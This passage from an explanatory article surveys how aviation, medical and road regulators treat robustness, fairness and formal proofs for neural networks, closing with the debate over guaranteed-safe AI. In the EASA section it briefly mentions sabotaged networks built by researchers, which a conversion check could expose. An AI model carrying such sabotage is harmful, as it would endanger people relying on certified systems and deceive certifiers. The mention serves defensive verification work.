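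The ACAS networks are also unusual in having an exact specification, which exists only because a conventional table came first. Cofer similarly notes that for simple aviation functions in general, engineers could do without a network and use one to save memory or computing time. Networks are hardest to replace in vision, where he notes that their size and requirements also make them the hardest to verify.

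## What regulators ask for and what experts expect

None of the main rules for AI in aviation, medicine and road traffic requires a formal proof that a model is robust or fair. Most call for tests, documents and monitoring, and few set a numerical limit. European aviation guidance comes closest to rewarding proof, but so far it excludes the functions where proof would be most useful.

### European aviation guidance

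In March 2024 EASA published a concept paper that describes what applicants should expect until binding rules exist. One of its objectives is to verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and on inputs chosen to mislead it. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for this purpose but says they seem limited to "local evaluations". That fairly describes the proofs for image networks, though verifiers have covered whole regions of inputs for the small collision-avoidance networks. EASA also suggests using formal tools to find misleading inputs and retraining the model on them, which would improve the model but not produce a certificate.

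A related EASA objective covers small fluctuations, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain. Taken literally, this is close to global robustness, which no useful classifier can fully satisfy. EASA avoids the problem by asking for selected cases, including unusual ones, rather than a statement about every input.

EASA's strongest wording on formal methods concerns a narrower question, whether converting a trained model to run on the aircraft's computer, often with a different number format, harms the model's properties. The applicant has to show that it doesn't, and EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal ones. The specification can be exact here because the converted network should agree with the original. Suppose the top score leads by at least 0.3 throughout some region, and a verifier proves that the conversion changes no score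 there by more than 0.1. The lead on the aircraft is then at least 0.1, so the decision stays the same. If the verifier models the flight computer's arithmetic correctly, such a check would also expose the sabotaged networks that Szász and colleagues built.

EASA's concept paper sets no perturbation radius and no minimum share of inputs on which a model must be robust. Applicants propose their own measures and acceptable levels, which EASA can reject.

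At first, EASA will accept machine learning only in components below the two highest design assurance levels, A and B. Its reasons are limited experience and the lack of agreed ways to meet some objectives at the highest levels. At level C, the allowable failure rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate with 95% confidence. A thousand simulators running at normal speed could do that in less than two weeks. Level B would take 30 million hours and level A three billion. Applicants can therefore often manage without a formal proof at the levels EASA accepts, but would have little chance without one at levels A and B. Starting with less dangerous functions is sensible, but it gives companies little reason to pay for formal verification now.

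EASA also commissioned research into how applicants could meet its objectives. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could separate these factors, and all needed expert judgement. This matters for formal proof too, because a verifier can confirm that a property holds throughout a domain without showing that the domain matches the conditions aircraft will meet.

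### Fairness in the cockpit and control tower

EASA treats fairness as part of ethics. Under its 2024 objective, applicants should avoid unfair bias in data and models that "could have a negative impact on performance and safety". A later EASA presentation, *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, omits this qualification. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links the objective to the part of the EU AI Act on biased data, which also covers discrimination and fundamental rights. EASA may therefore be moving towards a broader duty, although slides often shorten the official text. EASA doesn't say which fairness measure a system should satisfy.

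Fairness matters for software that processes speech, though it may seem irrelevant to a system that tracks aircraft. Galibert and colleagues studied software that turns air traffic controllers' spoken instructions into text. Their target was a word error rate of 10% regardless of accent, background noise or speed of speech. Suppose 80% of the speech comes from controllers with French accents and the rest from controllers with Chinese accents, and the error rates are 8% and 18%. The average is 10%, but the error rate for the second group is more than twice that for the first. A limit for each accent would reveal this difference, and testers could check it with recordings. A proof would be much harder, because someone would have to define every way an accent can change a sound.

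### Proposed European rules

Binding rules are still being developed. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal will apply these standards to particular parts of aviation.

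In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behaviour of a learning system because there are too many possible inputs. EASA aims instead to keep the uncertainty within known limits. Verifying every behaviour is indeed impossible for large networks, or when testing inputs one at a time, but for small networks a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs in a single proof.

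The same post describes a proposal to let systems that make flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A drop from level B to level C would reduce the DO-178C objectives from 69 to 62. The proposal partly answers the complaint that slow certification keeps useful systems away from people who would benefit. But the applicant would have to demonstrate an overall benefit, which a proof of robustness can't do. A system that improves safety on average can also be dangerous in rare situations, as Waymo's school bus incidents showed.

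EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. In the summary, EASA asks for robustness testing and does not mention formal methods. It also says that an AI-based tool might not need approval itself if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This principle could help formal methods, because a company could let an AI system search for a proof if a separate, trusted program checked the result.

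### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA settles each application separately, as it did with the cruise-level adviser, and intends to write broader standards later. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
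- expected error in use
- confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data

Applicants will have to set requirements for each of these six and show that the finished system meets them. A verifier could provide direct evidence about sensitivity, and about behaviour where engineers can state exactly what the model should do. Expected error and confidence are statistical and depend on how often each situation occurs. None of the six concerns fairness between groups of people.

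The FAA and EASA are helping to write a joint standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard is still a draft. In August 2025, the target for publishing it was June 2026 (Jahn, 2025). The target is now December 31, 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

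The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. The FAA also worries that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model performs. Conventional software certification has the same emphasis, but there a reviewer can follow each requirement into the code. A careful training process gives less assurance about how a neural network will behave. A formal proof is evidence about the finished model, so it fits the FAA's preference, though the FAA hasn't asked for one.

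### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and guard against inputs designed to deceive it. The Act mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. It doesn't define a perturbation radius or require a proof.

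The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps against them. It doesn't specify which group fairness measure providers must meet, such as equal error rates or equal predictive value. An imperfect model usually can't satisfy all of these measures, so two providers could both claim to have dealt with bias while meeting incompatible requirements.

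The amount of outside scrutiny depends on the type of system. A "notified body" is an independent organisation that a government designates to assess products.

| Type of system | Who assesses it under the Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and dispatching ambulances | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it fully applies official European standards, otherwise a notified body |
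| AI in medical devices that already need outside review | A notified body |
| AI in aircraft and cars | Aviation and vehicle authorities, under their own rules |

These rules can treat two systems differently even when a mistake by either could leave a dying patient waiting. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If triage software counts as a medical device that needs outside review, a notified body examines it. Software that decides which caller gets the next ambulance may not be a medical device, in which case its provider can assess it alone.

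A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the official "harmonised" standards. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover, so much of what "appropriate" means in practice will depend on them.

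ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to prove the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to choose a property and an input domain, and the main kinds of verifier. The standard is voluntary and lets its users decide how much robustness to require. Following it brings no legal advantage under the AI Act unless a harmonised standard adopts it. Adoption would be the simplest way to start making proofs legally advantageous in Europe, since the Act would not need to change.

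### Medical rules

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers describe their data, test the device on separate data, and report results for relevant groups of patients with confidence intervals. The recommendations are not legally binding, and they set no general limit on how much results may differ between groups. Makers who followed them would supply much of the information that Lin and colleagues found missing from the published summaries.

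Numerical targets usually apply to a single product. After authorising the retina test IDx-DR, the FDA created a rule for similar software. The rule requires clinical data on what share of ill and healthy patients the device classifies correctly and how often its positive and negative results are right, but it sets no minimum for any of these. The targets of 85% and 82.5% applied only to the IDx-DR trial. This flexibility is reasonable, because an acceptable miss rate depends on the disease and on what would happen to patients without the test.

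A separate American rule from 2024 required hospitals, rather than manufacturers, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Checking inputs is easy, but it misses proxies, such as past spending, which one algorithm used to estimate illness.

### Road rules

Road regulation contains some unusually exact requirements. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Suppose another car cuts in and is moving more slowly by v metres per second. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time until impact at current speeds, measured as the other car enters the lane, is more than

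v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared. While the car brakes to remove a speed difference of v, the gap between the cars shrinks by v²/12. Without braking, the gap would shrink by that much in v/12 seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allow for delay. If the speed difference is 10 metres per second, the car must avoid any collision that is more than 1.18 seconds away. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

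A verifier could check planning software against this requirement, given assumptions about the brakes and the road, but the proof would not show that the cameras had detected the other car. The regulation relies on tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. The UN later drafted rules for automated driving in general, which rely on a written safety case that an authority audits, along with tests and monitoring in traffic.

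The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the American rate of one death per 80 million miles is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the European target is nearly four times as strict. A fleet would have to operate for 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. This would take a fleet of Waymo's size about four years, if each car covered 50,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles per hour. Although the target is only indicative, it gives authorities a specific figure to compare with the evidence.

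A German law of 2021 comes close to requiring individual fairness. If an automated car can't avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics. A planner that receives no information about age or sex can't weigh lives by them directly, and a verifier could confirm that a planner with that information doesn't use it this way. But neither safeguard would help a child whom the cameras failed to detect, and missed detection is probably the more common danger to people in the road.

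### What practitioners think

Surveys provide little evidence on whether certifiers would trust a proof about a neural network. EASA (2025) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, about two-thirds rejected at least one use, and a strong majority wanted robust regulation and oversight. These results don't show what evidence the overseers should demand. JDA Solutions' *The promise of AI's power and application of Aviation's 10⁻⁹ safety risk* gives the sample size as 231. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the two-thirds would be about 6 percentage points, but people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

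A survey on conventional software is more relevant to proof. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, questioned 216 people from industry and universities. They found growing interest in formal methods, which respondents considered useful but hard to use. The main obstacles included scaling to large systems and a lack of skills and education. AI programming agents may have made the lack of skills less of an obstacle since then, as the success of Vibecheck suggests, but they have done less to help with scaling.

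The joint committee's failure to agree on levels A and B may be the best available evidence of what certifiers expect. Its members come from manufacturers, universities and the authorities themselves, and have worked on the subject since 2019. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, also concludes that safe use in critical systems will require significant advances in certification. It considers new standards and run-time assurance, the approach used for the Collins avoidance planner.

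### Proofs for general AI systems

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems that are far more capable than a collision-avoidance network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The seventeen authors include Wing, who set out the agenda for formal methods in trustworthy AI, and Barrett, one of Reluplex's creators.

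The guarantee can be a proof that the probability of harm stays below some limit, and the world model can be a set of possible descriptions if nobody knows which one is right. An AI could also propose a plan or a small controller for the verifier to check instead of the AI's weights. This avoids having to prove anything about billions of weights, much as the Collins design does.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Dickson argues that the hazards that worry people most, such as a new molecule that harms the human body, are too complex to model accurately. Even a good model needs measurements of its starting conditions, which can be costly or impossible to get. Dickson also doubts that AI will ease these problems soon enough to help.

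A simple bound makes the disagreement clearer. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm when the world model is right, and δ the probability that it is wrong. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If a verifier proves a limit of one in a billion on the probability of failure (ε), but there is a 1% chance (δ) that the world model leaves out something important, the overall limit is only about 1%. A better verifier can reduce ε, but reducing δ requires evidence about the world. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty in 1993 about proofs for conventional software.

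Such proofs can still be useful despite Dickson's argument. Engineers routinely rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, which they can test against measurements. They can also monitor a system in use and switch to a safe fallback when the world stops behaving as the model predicts. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that two aircraft could not collide is a small example of the whole proposal, with limits on the aircraft's movement as its world model. The guarantee weakened when they relaxed those limits, which is consistent with Dickson's objection, but the limits were explicit, so an authority could compare them with records of real flights.

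Dickson was too pessimistic about the mathematical part, where AI has become much better since 2024. It can write long proofs that a computer checks, and it wrote nearly all of the second-best verifier in the 2026 competition. Progress on world models is harder to turn into guarantees, because a network may predict molecules' effects correctly nearly every time and still provide no limit on its error for the next molecule. ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

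The proposal is most convincing where people already have reliable models and can agree on what counts as harm. Engineers have tested the equations that describe an aircraft's motion for a century, but a medical chatbot would need a world model that predicts how frightened patients will interpret its advice and what they will do next.
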